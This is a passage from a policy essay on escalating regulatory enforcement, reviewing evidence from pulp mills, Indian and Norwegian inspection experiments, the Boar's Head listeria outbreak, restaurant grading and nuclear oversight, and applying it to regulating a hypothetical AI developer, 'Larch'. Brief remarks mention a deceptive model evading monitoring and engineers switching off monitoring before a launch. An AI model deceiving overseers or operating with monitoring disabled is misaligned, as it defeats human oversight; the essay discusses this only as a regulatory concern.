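The milder steps can be studied more directly in a different industry. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, examined 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. Each mill had a permit limiting two common forms of water pollution and had to report its discharges every month. Over the nine years, regulators inspected the mills 2,132 times, and the mills committed 423 violations. Regulators responded with 24 fines, averaging $48,000, and 44 formal nonmonetary actions, such as notices of noncompliance and administrative orders.

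Shimshack and Ward estimated how a regulator's fine against any mill in a state changed the chance that mills there would violate their permits in the following year, controlling for inspections, production, mill size and local conditions. One additional fine reduced the statewide chance of a violation by about two thirds. Nearly all of this reduction came from an effect common to every mill in the state, and they detected no further improvement at the fined mill. In the second year, the common effect shrank to a reduction of about 27%.

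Most of the improvement came from general deterrence. If these mills are a guide, fining Larch would improve Tamarack's behaviour almost as much as Larch's own. Studies that measure only the fined firm's response would miss most of the benefit, and Shimshack and Ward point out that earlier research did this.

In the study, formal notices and orders had no detectable effect on the mills that received them or on their neighbours. This counts against the hope that most cases will end on the lower steps, but it doesn't show that warnings are useless. With only 44 such actions, a modest effect would be hard to detect, and the study didn't count informal phone calls. Regulators also imposed only one fine for every 18 or so violations, so a mill that received a notice had little reason to think a fine would follow. A notice from an agency that reliably escalates might have worked better.

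The two-thirds estimate also deserves some caution because it rests on only 24 fines, imposed by eight of the 23 regulatory authorities. A state that starts fining mills may be getting tougher in other ways at the same time, and the whole change would then be attributed to the fine. In a much cruder comparison that Shimshack and Ward used as a check, violation rates were 62% lower in years following a fine than in other years, close to their main estimate.

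### Two experiments

Regulators usually inspect firms they suspect, so it is hard to tell from ordinary records whether enforcement improves behaviour or is simply aimed at firms that already behave badly. Two research teams avoided this problem by having regulators select firms at random.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, regulators can close a polluting plant, cut off its utilities or force it to install equipment, but they have few inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a project summary by the research network J-PAL, describes how the state's pollution regulator assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants for extra inspections. Each got at least one in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. As a result, these plants were inspected more than twice as often as the other 479.

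Compliance improved only slightly. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the extra inspections were poorly targeted. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be worst. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest might get ten. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random, even though the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting.

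This supports concentrating on suspected offenders, as Harrington does with his watched group. It also shows that a severe sanction at the top and more visits at the bottom are not enough, because visits change very little at plants that already comply or that the regulator does not intend to punish.

The Norwegian experiment comes closer to testing a warning-first policy. In 2007, Norway's environmental agency began enforcing rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys and electronics. It had previously paid little attention to these rules, which covered about 2,000 importers. When the agency finds a violation, it normally sends a warning letter with a deadline for correcting it, and only firms that fail to respond adequately face formal sanctions.

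Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, reports an experiment in which the agency assigned three treatments at random. Some firms received a letter announcing much more frequent inspections, some had to audit themselves using the agency's form, and others had an official visit and fill in the same form. The agency audited many of the same firms again the following year. It carried out 534 audits in all, 114 of them on site.

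| Comparison | Share of firms with a violation |
|---|---|
| Official visited / firm audited itself | 54% / 30% |
| Audited the previous year / not audited | 26% / 41% |
| Received the letter / did not receive it | 41% / 33% |

The letter did not reduce violations. Firms that received it had slightly more, but the difference was small enough to be chance. An audit reduced the chance of a violation the next year by 15 percentage points. The reduction was 28 points after an official's visit and 12 points after a self-audit.

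Telle argues that the agency's use of warnings may explain both results. A firm that expects a second chance has no reason to comply until the agency catches it, however often inspectors come. Once caught, it has a reason to comply because it has used up its second chance. The deterrence condition predicts this behavior when a corrective window is guaranteed.

Other explanations are possible. Some firms may not have read or believed the letter. Firms also learn from an audit what the rules require, which could improve their behaviour even if they feared no penalty. And because most of the audits were self-audits, some firms may have learned mainly how to fill in the form. Still, firms were assigned at random, and the experiment is the most direct evidence here that a policy of warning first can weaken prevention while encouraging repair.

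The wider evidence mostly favours enforcement but relies on weaker methods. Telle reports that Gray and Shimshack, in a 2011 review of mainly North American research, found strong specific and general deterrence but warned that strategic behaviour by firms and regulators could bias the results. Telle also cites a study of American nuclear plants that found no specific deterrence from safety inspections. Blundell and colleagues note that Shimshack, in a 2014 review, called environmental enforcement "both understudied and controversial".

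Shimshack and Ward showed in a 2008 study that tougher enforcement can lead plants that already comply to cut their discharges further below the limit. This need not reflect any change in the plants' values, because a plant whose discharges vary from day to day may want a margin of safety.

### Was compliance ever that high?

The figures above appear to confirm the Harrington paradox of high compliance despite few inspections and small fines. In Blundell and colleagues' study, 95.6% of plants complied in an average quarter, and in Shimshack and Ward's, about 98% of mills complied in an average month.

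Only about 2% of mills violated their permits in a given month, but 99 of the 217 did so at least once in nine years. The industry can therefore be described as 98% compliant or as one in which almost half the mills broke the rules. A regulator worried about a single catastrophic failure should care more about the second figure.

The averages also mix trivial and serious offences. In *A dissolving paradox*, Nyborg and Telle (2004) found few inspections, very few fines and few serious violations in Norwegian enforcement records, which looked like the usual pattern. Minor violations were common and the agency did little about them, but firms had good reason to expect punishment for serious ones. This suggests that firms respond to the threat they actually face, which leaves little of the paradox to explain.

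Some violations never enter the records. A plant in compliance under the Clean Air Act had an 8.5% chance of an inspection each quarter, or about one every three years, so a plant listed as compliant may simply not have been inspected recently. In Telle's experiment, self-audits found violations at 30% of importers, while visits to similar firms found them at 54%, so self-reporting missed more than two fifths of the offenders. Some of those offenders may have been unaware of the rules rather than dishonest. The importers were also new to enforcement, so American power stations may not conceal violations at the same rate.

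The paper mills seem to have been more truthful. If mills hid violations when nobody was watching, their reported pollution should have risen in months when an inspector was present. Shimshack and Ward found no significant difference. Lying was risky, because employees who falsified a report could go to prison, whereas only the company paid for excess pollution. But inspectors had to discuss each inspection with the mill's managers in advance, so a mill that hid violations could have passed this test by reducing its pollution only for the visit.

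Harrington's idea of leverage can hold even if compliance is lower than people once thought. Data from Blundell and colleagues suggest that the threat of closer monitoring influences plants. But high reported compliance is poor evidence that gentle enforcement works, since regulators who enforce gently also find fewer violations.

### The EPA's retreat

The escalating enforcement system that Blundell and colleagues studied has changed since their data ended in 2013. In 2014 the EPA narrowed the criteria for designating high-priority violators and abolished a "watch list" of those that were slow to fix their violations. Publicity about the list appears to have brought pressure from local politicians and environmental groups, so the EPA gave up an inexpensive deterrent.

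Enforcement has weakened further under the second Trump administration, according to the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group that favours stronger enforcement. Adjusted for inflation, penalties came to $40.9 million in 2025, about 16% less than in 2021. In the first years of the three previous presidential terms, they were $48.7 million (2021), $45.8 million (2017) and $55.5 million (2013).

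The figures on unresolved cases are more troubling, because a plant that can remain a high-priority violator for almost three years has little reason to fear escalation. As of January 2026, the EPA's database listed 697 facilities with high-priority air violations going back more than 34 months. Another 3,001 had been in serious breach of the Clean Water Act for at least three years. The Environmental Integrity Project found that only 12% of facilities with air pollution violations had faced any enforcement action in the past year.

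The problem is older than the current administration. An earlier count by the Environmental Integrity Project (2022) found 344 facilities where high-priority air violations had continued for at least three years without formal enforcement. The two counts use different definitions, so they don't show that the backlog has doubled. In 2005, Shimshack and Ward noted that the EPA's civil enforcement actions had fallen by more than a third in a decade.

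These numbers measure what the agency did, not how it affected pollution. If the paper mills are representative, fewer fines in 2025 should lead to more violations over the following two years, including at plants that have never paid a fine. That increase could easily be missing from the official records, because inspectors find fewer violations when they visit less often, and a plant that nobody visits stays "in compliance". Pollution measurements that don't depend on the plant or the inspector would be a better guide.

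### From smokestacks to AI models

A paper mill's permit sets a numerical limit, and its monthly reports show whether it stayed below it, so Shimshack and Ward could count violations even in months when no inspector came. No comparable measurement shows whether Larch's monitoring would catch a deceptive model. A regulator can tell that Larch's incident report is 20 days late, but would need to examine the company's systems to judge whether its safeguards work. If the regulator escalates only over violations that are easy to count, it will mostly escalate over paperwork.

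Repeated inspection also requires something stable to inspect. The Texas refinery still had much the same pipes when regulators returned in 2012, but an AI developer may have replaced its model by the time regulators return. A regulator could attach the record to the company instead of the model, so that a violation involving one model raises the penalty for a later violation involving another. Environmental law offers a precedent. *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages*, by Leisten and Vreugdenhil, studies a Texas system that links escalation across a firm's plants.

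The spillover effect of fines may transfer fairly well to AI. The mills had to learn about their regulator by watching how it treated others in the state, and the leading AI companies are few enough to watch one another closely. A single public fine, even a fairly small one, might change what they all expect from the regulator. But the effect would be hard to measure. Blundell and colleagues had more than two million quarterly observations, while an AI regulator might have a dozen companies and a handful of cases, so officials will probably have to rely on judgement for years.

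One advantage of having so few companies is that a regulator responsible for a dozen AI developers could visit all of them every year, if it had enough qualified staff. Gujarat's inspectors had to guess which of many plants were worst, and random visits wasted their time. The Norwegian results suggest that annual visits would be worth the expense, because officials found violations at far more firms than the firms' own audits did, and their visits led to a larger improvement.

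## What has escalating enforcement done in food safety?

American meat plants have a government inspector on site every working day, far more inspection than any refinery or paper mill gets. The chance of detection, p in the deterrence condition, is about as high as a regulator can make it. Food safety is therefore a good case for studying how an enforcement ladder works when violations are easy to find and the outcome depends on how officials respond.

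### Two American ladders

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees meat and poultry through its Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS). A plant can't sell meat without a mark of inspection, so FSIS can close a plant by withdrawing its inspectors. eCFR's *Rules of Practice* (1999), the online text of the enforcement regulation, sets out most of the steps before that.

| Step | What it means for the plant | Who normally takes it |
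|---|---|---|
| Noncompliance record | A written account of the breach, which the plant must correct | The inspector in the plant |
| Regulatory control action | The inspector holds back product, rejects equipment or a room, or slows or stops a line | The inspector in the plant |
| Notice of intended enforcement | Three business days to contest the case or show how the plant will comply | The FSIS district office |
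| Withholding or suspension | No mark of inspection, or no inspectors, for some or all of the plant | The FSIS district office |
| Withdrawal of inspection | Permanent loss of federal inspection, with a right to a hearing | The head of FSIS |

After the notice, the plant has a very short time to correct the problem. If FSIS suspends the plant, it can provide another chance to make corrections by holding the suspension "in abeyance", which lets the plant operate on agreed conditions. FSIS can also skip the notice if a plant has shipped adulterated food or is dirty enough to adulterate its products.

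This ladder has two weaknesses. FSIS may send a notice over "multiple or recurring noncompliances", but the regulation sets no number. The agency also can't fine a plant for being dirty. Stopping a line costs the plant money, but otherwise there is little between an instruction to clean up and a threat of closure. FSIS therefore has a milder form of the problem Ayres and Braithwaite saw with the broadcasting regulator that can only take a station off the air.

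The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees most other food, and its inspectors come far less often. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 requires FDA to inspect high-risk American facilities at least every three years and the rest at least every five. An FDA inspector who finds problems leaves the firm a list of observations, called a Form 483. The firm normally has 15 business days to reply if it wants the agency to consider its answer before deciding whether to send a warning letter. If FDA sends one, it asks for a plan of correction within another 15 business days. The letter carries no penalty, but FDA publishes it, so customers and competitors can read it.

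The 2011 act added two tougher steps. FDA can order a recall when food is reasonably likely to cause serious illness or death, though it must first give the firm a chance to recall the food voluntarily. On similar grounds, it can suspend a facility's registration, which stops the facility from distributing food. The agency can also ask a court to seize food or to forbid a firm to operate until it meets set conditions. Firms often agree to such an order in a consent decree instead of fighting it.

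FDA rarely suspends a food facility's registration or orders a recall. Its first suspension came in November 2012, against Sunland, a peanut butter maker in New Mexico whose products had given 42 people salmonella. Sunland had shipped at least part of eight lots of nut butter in which its own tests had found the bacteria. A consent decree followed the next month. FDA did not issue its first mandatory recall order until 2018, against a Las Vegas seller of kratom, a plant-based supplement.

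FDA rarely uses the top steps, which isn't a failure in itself, since most firms recall food when the agency asks them to. It has more trouble with the lower steps. Firms have little reason to take the first step seriously if they doubt that an inspector will come back. *Challenges Remain in FDA's Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2017), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, found that for almost half of the most serious violations, FDA did not return within a year to check that the facility had fixed the problem. For 17% of these violations, it did not return at all.

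### Boar's Head

Boar's Head made ham, bologna, frankfurters and liverwurst at its plant in Jarratt, Virginia. Inspectors were there every day and recorded what they saw, so FSIS can't blame infrequent visits for what happened. The inspectors worked for the state of Virginia under an agreement with FSIS. They had the same training and followed the same rules as federal inspectors, and they entered their findings in the federal database.

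Inspectors recorded about 92 violations at Boar's Head between January 2022 and the start of August 2023, and another 69 over the following year, according to Agri-Pulse, an agricultural news service. That is about 160 in 31 months, or one every six days. The problems went back to at least 2019, according to documents described in *Boar's Head inspection documents show years of safety problems preceded outbreak* (Beach, 2026).

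In a deeper assessment in September and October 2022, federal enforcement officers found green mould, holes in the walls, and thick, flaking rust directly above areas where staff handled food that customers would eat without cooking. *Has FSIS been “asleep at the switch” since 2022?* reproduces their report. Marler, who wrote the piece, is a lawyer for victims of food poisoning, but the wording of the report is the agency's own. The officers wrote that the major deficiencies "could pose imminent threat to product". They recommended more noncompliance records and concluded: "No follow up visit is necessary."

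Inspectors did use the second enforcement step during that assessment. On the morning of 28 September, they tagged a dirty area as rejected at 5:41. The tag came off at 6:46, so the plant lost about an hour, and enforcement for the next violation began again at the first step. A company spokeswoman later told *The New York Times* that no enforcement action had followed the assessment, according to the Washington Examiner's *USDA flagged safety and health violations in Boar’s Head plant*.

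By July 2024 people in several states were falling ill with listeria, a bacterium that thrives in cold, wet places and is especially dangerous to older people. FSIS opened an investigation on 12 July and reviewed its own records on the plant. FSIS (2024) counted 35 noncompliance records in the six months to 18 July and no enforcement actions. Inspectors had found meat residue on surfaces before production, flies in vats of pickling solution, black mould and water dripping from a ceiling. In response to a question on the review form about whether the agency could justify immediate enforcement, the official wrote that there would be none and that FSIS would begin another assessment.

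A Maryland health department employee bought an unopened tube of Boar's Head liverwurst at a Baltimore shop, and on 25 July the state laboratory confirmed that it contained listeria. FSIS suspended the liverwurst line that day and the whole plant on 29 July, after genetic tests matched the sample to the outbreak. FSIS went from issuing noncompliance records to suspending the plant without sending a notice of intended enforcement in between. The company recalled over 7 million pounds of meat and closed the plant in September. The outbreak made 61 people ill, put 60 of them in hospital and killed 10.

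Boar's Head's chief operating officer defended the company's record in a letter to a member of Congress. He wrote that inspectors had performed thousands of tasks in a year and found 69 issues, and that local managers had corrected every one. The Office of Rep. McClellan (2024) republished a *Washington Post* account that quotes the letter. According to Gumbrecht, in *‘Major deficiencies’ found at Boar’s Head plant*, FSIS had also told CNN earlier that the plant had taken corrective actions "in keeping with FSIS regulations".

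If both statements are true, the plant complied with the first step of the ladder about 160 times and remained dangerous. The guaranteed corrective window described earlier excused only a firm's first violation, but at Jarratt nearly every violation went unpunished as long as someone corrected it afterwards. Former staff described managers who responded to these incentives. The person who managed sanitation at the plant in 2023 told the *Post* that superiors had said there was no need to fix everything so fast. Another former employee said managers cared more about filling orders than about cleanliness. Boar's Head did not comment on these accounts, and the sanitation manager was in a dispute with the company over being fired.

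### Why nobody escalated

Several officials could have escalated enforcement against the plant. The state inspectors could have rejected equipment for longer or stopped lines more often. The officers who came in 2022 could have recommended a notice of intended enforcement or at least another visit. The FSIS district office in Raleigh could have sent a notice at any time, since the recorded violations were clearly both multiple and recurring. It did not need to wait for a positive test, because persistent insanitary conditions are sufficient grounds.

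Each of them could also assume that someone or something else would raise the alarm. FSIS ran an algorithm every month to flag plants with many violations of the rules most relevant to public health. From April to June 2024, Jarratt's violation rate was 1.47%, below the early-warning threshold of 2.49%, so the plant could have had two thirds more such violations without setting off an alert. The rate falls as inspectors perform more tasks that find no violations, and it does not reflect whether the same fault keeps coming back.

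Product tests were also falsely reassuring, and gave less warning than the inspectors' notes about residue and dripping water. FSIS sampled products at Jarratt every month, the highest frequency in its routine programme, and all the results in the six months before the outbreak investigation were acceptable. Even on 24 and 25 July, with the outbreak under way, only one of the 81 samples the agency took in the plant tested positive. It came from a pallet jack, a small truck that staff moved between the raw and cooked areas.

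FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) named poor sanitation as a notable contributing factor. It acknowledged that inspectors should consider whether repeated violations add up to "a broader systemic failure", and that they needed better training and tools to do so. Inspectors now check every ready-to-eat meat or poultry plant weekly for signs of listeria risk, such as leaks and cracked floors. Supervisors must return in person when an assessment finds systemic problems. FSIS also promised to revise its algorithm and tightened its agreements with the states.

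These changes mostly give officials more information. District offices still decide case by case whether it justifies enforcement, the decision that went wrong at Jarratt. The return visits may matter more, because they would have reversed the worst choice of 2022. USDA also plans to expand testing at deli counters (Beach, 2026, *USDA to expand testing at deli counters*).

The Jarratt plant reopened in February 2026. Federal inspectors have replaced state inspectors there, and FSIS promised 90 days of heightened monitoring, according to Food Safety Magazine. In January 2025, the Justice Department was considering criminal charges, similar inspection records from other Boar's Head plants became public, and two members of Congress accused the company of a "culture of noncompliance" (Fortune, 2025). In *I asked USDA where the Boar’s Head criminal investigation stands*, Marler (2026) writes that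 FSIS sent him 78 pages that July but did not answer the question. Two years after the deaths, other meat companies still could not tell whether anyone would face prosecution, which weakens general deterrence.

We can't tell from one plant how often FSIS fails to escalate, and 160 records are easy to read as a clear warning now that ten people have died. Jarratt was below the alert threshold, so other plants presumably had worse rates and no outbreak. Still, bad luck is unlikely to explain why none of the 160 records led to a notice. If each had carried an independent 2% chance of leading to one, the chance of no notice at all would have been only about 4%.

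### Same violation, different inspector

An enforcement ladder also relies on different inspectors putting the same kitchen on the same step. Mascini and van Wijk tested this in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (2009), a study of an agency that wanted its inspectors to work responsively. They found that inspectors differed considerably in how they would respond to the same case, and that firms often perceived an inspector's style differently from how the inspector meant it.

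Both findings are awkward for the theory, because Scholz's tit-for-tat works only if firms can predict how the agency will respond. If the response depends on which inspector visits, a firm can't use one inspector's behavior to predict the agency's. A firm that mistakes friendly advice for weakness may stall, while one that mistakes it for a threat may call its lawyers. Responsive regulation requires more discretion than a fixed scale of fines, so differences between inspectors weaken it more.

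*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial in which half of the food inspectors at the health department of Seattle and King County took part in peer review for more than four months. They visited restaurants in pairs, scored violations separately and then discussed their differences. They disagreed 60% of the time when looking at identical conditions. The department used these disagreements to identify confusing parts of the health code, and worked through them in weekly meetings.

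Ho then compared over 28,000 inspections that staff in both groups had carried out alone. Inspectors who had been through peer review recorded 17% to 19% more violations than the others. Their results also seemed to vary less from one inspector to the next, but this finding is less certain than the increase in violations because a single department has few inspectors to compare. The county made peer review standard practice.

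The increase suggests that inspectors who work alone overlook violations or let them pass, and that a firm's clean record may partly reflect who inspected it. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) found that food inspectors cited fewer violations as their working day wore on, and more after visiting a place with bad results. Ho's trial did not measure whether restaurants became cleaner or fewer customers fell ill. Greater consistency makes graduated enforcement fairer and more predictable, but it achieves little if the agency then ignores the records, as happened at Jarratt.

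AI regulators may find it even harder to be consistent. Health codes specify what temperature a refrigerator should be, and inspectors still disagree. Two officials judging whether Larch's monitoring is adequate would have much less to go on. If they assessed the same system separately before comparing notes, the regulator would at least learn how much their judgments differ, and with a dozen developers this would take little extra work.

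### Grades in the window

A published hygiene grade could fill the gap between a private warning and closure. It drives customers away from a bad restaurant without a fine, and it lets other restaurants see what the inspectors found. For some years the best evidence for this came from Los Angeles County, which began issuing grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C.

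Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants, and that restaurants' revenue came to depend more on their hygiene. They also estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Diners switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so they concluded that restaurants had improved their hygiene.

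The health result did not hold up under closer study. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, redid the analysis with more hospital data and with illnesses that doctors must report by law. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced its grades, so illness was unusually high and likely to fall anyway. The same method gave a similar "effect" in other southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading.

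The higher scores are harder to dismiss, but inspectors award them. Ho had already studied more than 700,000 inspections in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) and found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A. In New York, which introduced letter grades in 2010, a good score was a poor predictor of how the same restaurant would do at its next inspection. An inspector who knows that one more point against a restaurant will take away its A has a reason to overlook something. Grading therefore still depends on officials being willing to penalize restaurants, a choice they face when they fill in the score sheet.

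The best evidence that grading reduces illness also comes from New York. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) found that salmonella infections fell 5.3% a year faster in the city than in the rest of the state after grading began. That result is encouraging, but it comes from comparing one city with its surroundings, the kind of comparison that misled researchers studying Los Angeles.

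Since 2010, councils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland have rated food businesses from 0 to 5 under the Food Hygiene Rating Scheme. A business with a poor rating can publish a reply and, once it has made improvements, ask for a new inspection. Like the watched firms in Harrington's model, it can earn a better standing by improving, and it has a reason to do so quickly. Businesses must display their ratings in Wales and Northern Ireland, but display is voluntary in England, so the businesses with the worst ratings there can choose not to show them on their premises.

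Ratings improved in Wales after display became compulsory in 2013. They also improved in England, so the display law can't explain all of the improvement in Wales. A Policy Studies Institute evaluation for the Food Standards Agency found modest gains in compliance as councils adopted the scheme. Researchers have found it much harder to show that the scheme prevents food poisoning, partly because most people who get ill never find out which meal caused it.

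Together, the studies support grades as a cheap way to make businesses care about their inspection results, but they don't establish that grades make food much safer. Grades also depend on customers who see them and can buy elsewhere. Liverwurst buyers in Baltimore could not have seen the inspection records from the Jarratt plant, and USDA refused the *Post*'s request for the 2022 assessment even after the outbreak. Supermarket chains might have acted on a published rating for the plant. For an AI developer, the equivalent audience would be the businesses that buy access to its models. A rating would be most useful to them if it measured something the developer couldn't inflate as easily as paperwork.

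### From records to action

FSIS could remove some of the discretion that failed at Jarratt by deciding in advance when a set of records becomes an enforcement case. For example, a third record of the same fault within 90 days could lead to a notice of intended enforcement, unless the district office explained in writing why it should not. Inspectors found residue on surfaces before production on 3 February, 29 February and 14 March 2024. Under this rule, the plant would have received a notice in mid-March, about eight weeks before the earliest production date in the full recall. Nobody can know whether this would have prevented the outbreak, and a rule designed around one disaster might lead to pointless notices for hundreds of harmless plants. But the plant's managers would have had three business days to explain why the residue kept coming back, which they never had to do when correcting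 each violation separately.

Under a counting rule, inspectors may hesitate to write the third record because it has serious consequences, just as they seem reluctant to take away a restaurant's A grade. An inspector might give a verbal warning instead, and the file would then understate the plant's problems. Peer review would help to catch this, since a second inspector would notice what the first had left out.

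Counting repeated incidents could help an AI regulator too. Larch might file four incident reports in a year, each on a different model and each with a prompt and convincing repair. All four might involve monitoring that engineers had switched off to meet a launch date. An official who closed each case separately would think the company was cooperative and could miss the shared cause.

Escalation also requires an official who is willing to impose the next sanction. The Jarratt plant was the largest private employer in its county, and more than 500 people lost their jobs when it closed. The inspectors who would have had to start the escalation saw its managers every day. In Scholz's theory, such frequent contact is the basis of cooperation, but it probably also makes escalation more unpleasant. An agency can make escalation easier by giving the decision to someone who doesn't work in the plant,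 as FSIS has begun to do with its supervisors' return visits. It could also use smaller sanctions. An official who would never risk closing a plant over meat residue might well fine it $20,000, but FSIS has no such fine.

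## Does enforcement change safety culture or only formal compliance?

Inspectors at the Jarratt meat plant got surfaces cleaned by recording what they found, but this apparently did little to make the managers care more about hygiene. Nuclear regulators have gone furthest in trying to change such attitudes, while American aviation regulators have acted on the belief that corrective action often works better than penalties. Judging either approach requires measuring safety culture, and all the usual measures can be misleading.

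### Surveys, reports and audits

Surveys are the most direct way to measure safety culture. They might ask employees whether they would stop a job that looked unsafe, or whether they trust their manager with bad news. But employees who fear their manager may also be afraid to answer honestly, so a workplace where people are afraid can still score well. Managers also have a reason to coach their staff once a regulator attaches consequences to the score. In 2004 the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told their officials to pay more attention to safety culture but not to survey plant staff, as McKenna recounts in *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (2023). Inspectors had to rely on their own observations and on data the NRC already held.

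Counting the problems that staff report is an alternative to asking them how they feel, but the counts are ambiguous. NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists the allegations that the agency receives from workers, contractors and anonymous sources at each site. Saint Lucie, a plant in Florida, had 4 in 2023, 21 in 2024 and 3 in 2025. The plant may have become more dangerous in 2024, its workers may have become more willing to speak up, or a single dispute may have led to many complaints. The drop in 2025 could mean that managers fixed the problem or that people gave up complaining. The number of people working at each site also varies. The new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia drew 29 allegations in 2022, while still under construction, and 2 in the first nine months of 2026.

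These counts are more informative when compared with failures that nobody can hide. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) separates minor findings that came to light because they had already harmed equipment or operations from those that inspectors had to look for. The first kind fell by a quarter to a half over 20 years. The second fell much more steeply between 2015 and 2020 and then rebounded, partly because inspectors had changed their view of what was worth recording and partly because of the pandemic. A similar comparison could work for Larch. If its engineers report more near misses while customers and outside researchers discover fewer faults, the engineers have probably become more candid. If both numbers rise, the models may have become more dangerous.

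Audits go deeper because outsiders interview people and read the records behind the official account, but they are expensive and depend on the auditor's skill. Under NRC's guidance for its own assessments, assessors infer values from what they can see, including how far a company's "policies, programs, and processes" give safety issues proper attention. A company that has prepared for the visit can improve its policies faster than its habits.

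### The nuclear ladder

In 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that corrosion had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. Investigators named weaknesses in safety culture as the root cause, and inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had missed them. The commissioners considered and rejected both a regulation on safety culture and a routine inspection of it. Instead, from 2006, the NRC built safety culture into the action matrix, its existing system of escalating responses.

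The NRC gives each inspection finding and performance indicator a colour. Green means very low safety significance, white means low to moderate, and yellow and red mean greater significance. Under the agency's manual (NRC), the colours determine which of five columns a plant is in.

| Column | What puts a plant there | NRC's response | Attention to safety culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results | Normal inspections | No separate assessment |
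| 2 | One or two white results in the same broad area, such as reactor safety | Inspectors review the company's analysis of the causes | Inspectors check that the company considered it |
| 3 | Three white results in the same area, or one yellow | A wider inspection and a public meeting | The company examines whether its culture contributed; NRC may request an independent assessment |
| 4 | Several yellow results, one red, or serious problems that recur or spread | A much deeper inspection and a meeting with the commissioners | An outside assessment, and normally NRC's own |
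| 5 | NRC no longer trusts the company to protect the public | A shutdown order | As in column 4 |

A plant stays in column 4 until NRC has verified a list of commitments made by the company, even if every original finding is closed. NRC may then continue some of the extra scrutiny for another two years. At Jarratt, by contrast, a rejected area returned to use after an hour.

McKenna's team of NRC staff reviewed the records for 2007 to 2021 and judged this oversight "highly effective" for plants in column 4. Five plants had reached column 4 since 2006, and each assessment found several weaknesses in safety culture. Under pressure from NRC inspectors, the company running one plant concluded that its managers had missed a decline in safety culture because they paid too little attention to it. None of the five plants later returned to column 3 or 4.

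That record is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Two of the five plants, Fort Calhoun and Pilgrim, have since closed permanently, so they had less time to relapse. Plants also enter column 4 at their worst, when some improvement is likely anyway. And the culture assessment came with intensive inspection and the prospect of a shutdown, so nobody can say which of the three caused the improvement.

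Two plants entered column 3 after NRC had flagged possible culture problems in 2008. Inspectors accepted the companies' own analyses and chose not to assess the culture independently. Both plants were back in column 3 in 2010, and their performance had declined further by 2011. Two other plants, which entered column 3 in 2010 and 2012, had shown no lasting signs of a weak culture. They recovered without a full assessment and had not slipped beyond column 2 in the decade since. Four plants can't prove much, but they suggest that companies with a poor safety culture don't assess it reliably.

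In columns 1 and 2, where nearly all plants sit, the NRC relies on tags. Inspectors can tag a finding with the habit that contributed most to it, such as poor decision-making or failure to fix known problems, and about 80% of green findings get a tag. Among column 1 plants with 14 or more human performance tags in a year, 42% moved to a worse column the next year, compared with 18% of the rest. So the tags give some warning. But inspectors produce both the tags and the findings that can move a plant to a worse column, and where they find many small faults, they are also likely to find a big one.

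The warnings did not reliably get companies to act. Before 2015, four findings with the same tag within a year could lead NRC to declare a formal "cross-cutting issue", which brought letters and meetings. Companies could ignore these for years, and some had several issues open through several reviews without doing anything meaningful about them. After one plant reached column 4, NRC looked back and found that it had used every option the programme allowed, and that its efforts had been "ineffective in creating substantial and sustained improvement".

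NRC then made the warnings rarer. In 2015 it raised the threshold for declaring a cross-cutting issue, and by the time of McKenna's review no plant had met the new threshold for human performance or problem-solving. NRC also began to require three white results instead of two before placing a plant in column 3. One plant later received three white results in four years and then a yellow one. Under the old rule, NRC could have examined that plant's culture earlier. Some NRC staff defended the change, arguing that a higher threshold for intervention should apply to safety culture too.

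NRC did have one apparent success with a mild step. It asked a company to look into whether staff in a plant's radiation protection department were afraid to raise concerns. The company found that they were and acted quickly, and a follow-up inspection found that the fear had gone. This is a single case, chosen as an example by NRC's own staff, but it concerns culture and not just violations. It also involves the one part of safety culture that NRC can enforce by law, since companies may not retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns. The agency still uses this power. In a news release, NRC (2026) announced a "chilling effect letter" to the nuclear company Holtec after an inspection found a chilled work environment.

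In 2025 no American reactor was in a column where the NRC would examine safety culture in depth. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 90 of the 95 reactors were in column 1 and the other five in column 2. The industry has probably become safer, since events that could have led towards reactor damage have fallen by about 60% since 2000, according to King. But an agency that examines culture only after performance has dropped learns little about the culture of plants that are performing well, some of which may just have been lucky.

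The regulator will soon inspect plants less. In March 2026 the commissioners approved King's proposals with changes (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The plan cuts routine inspection hours by 38% and raises the threshold for recording minor findings. King lists slower detection of declining safety and a possible effect on cross-cutting issues among the drawbacks. The second is plausible because inspectors can't tag a finding they never record. King also wanted to end the regular team inspection of how plants find and fix their problems, but the commissioners kept it and made it every three years instead of two. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* (Obadina and Siwy) shows the team shrinking from four people to two and its scope from four areas to one, the company's system for correcting problems. The old inspection also covered whether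 staff felt free to raise concerns, which other inspectors can still look into.

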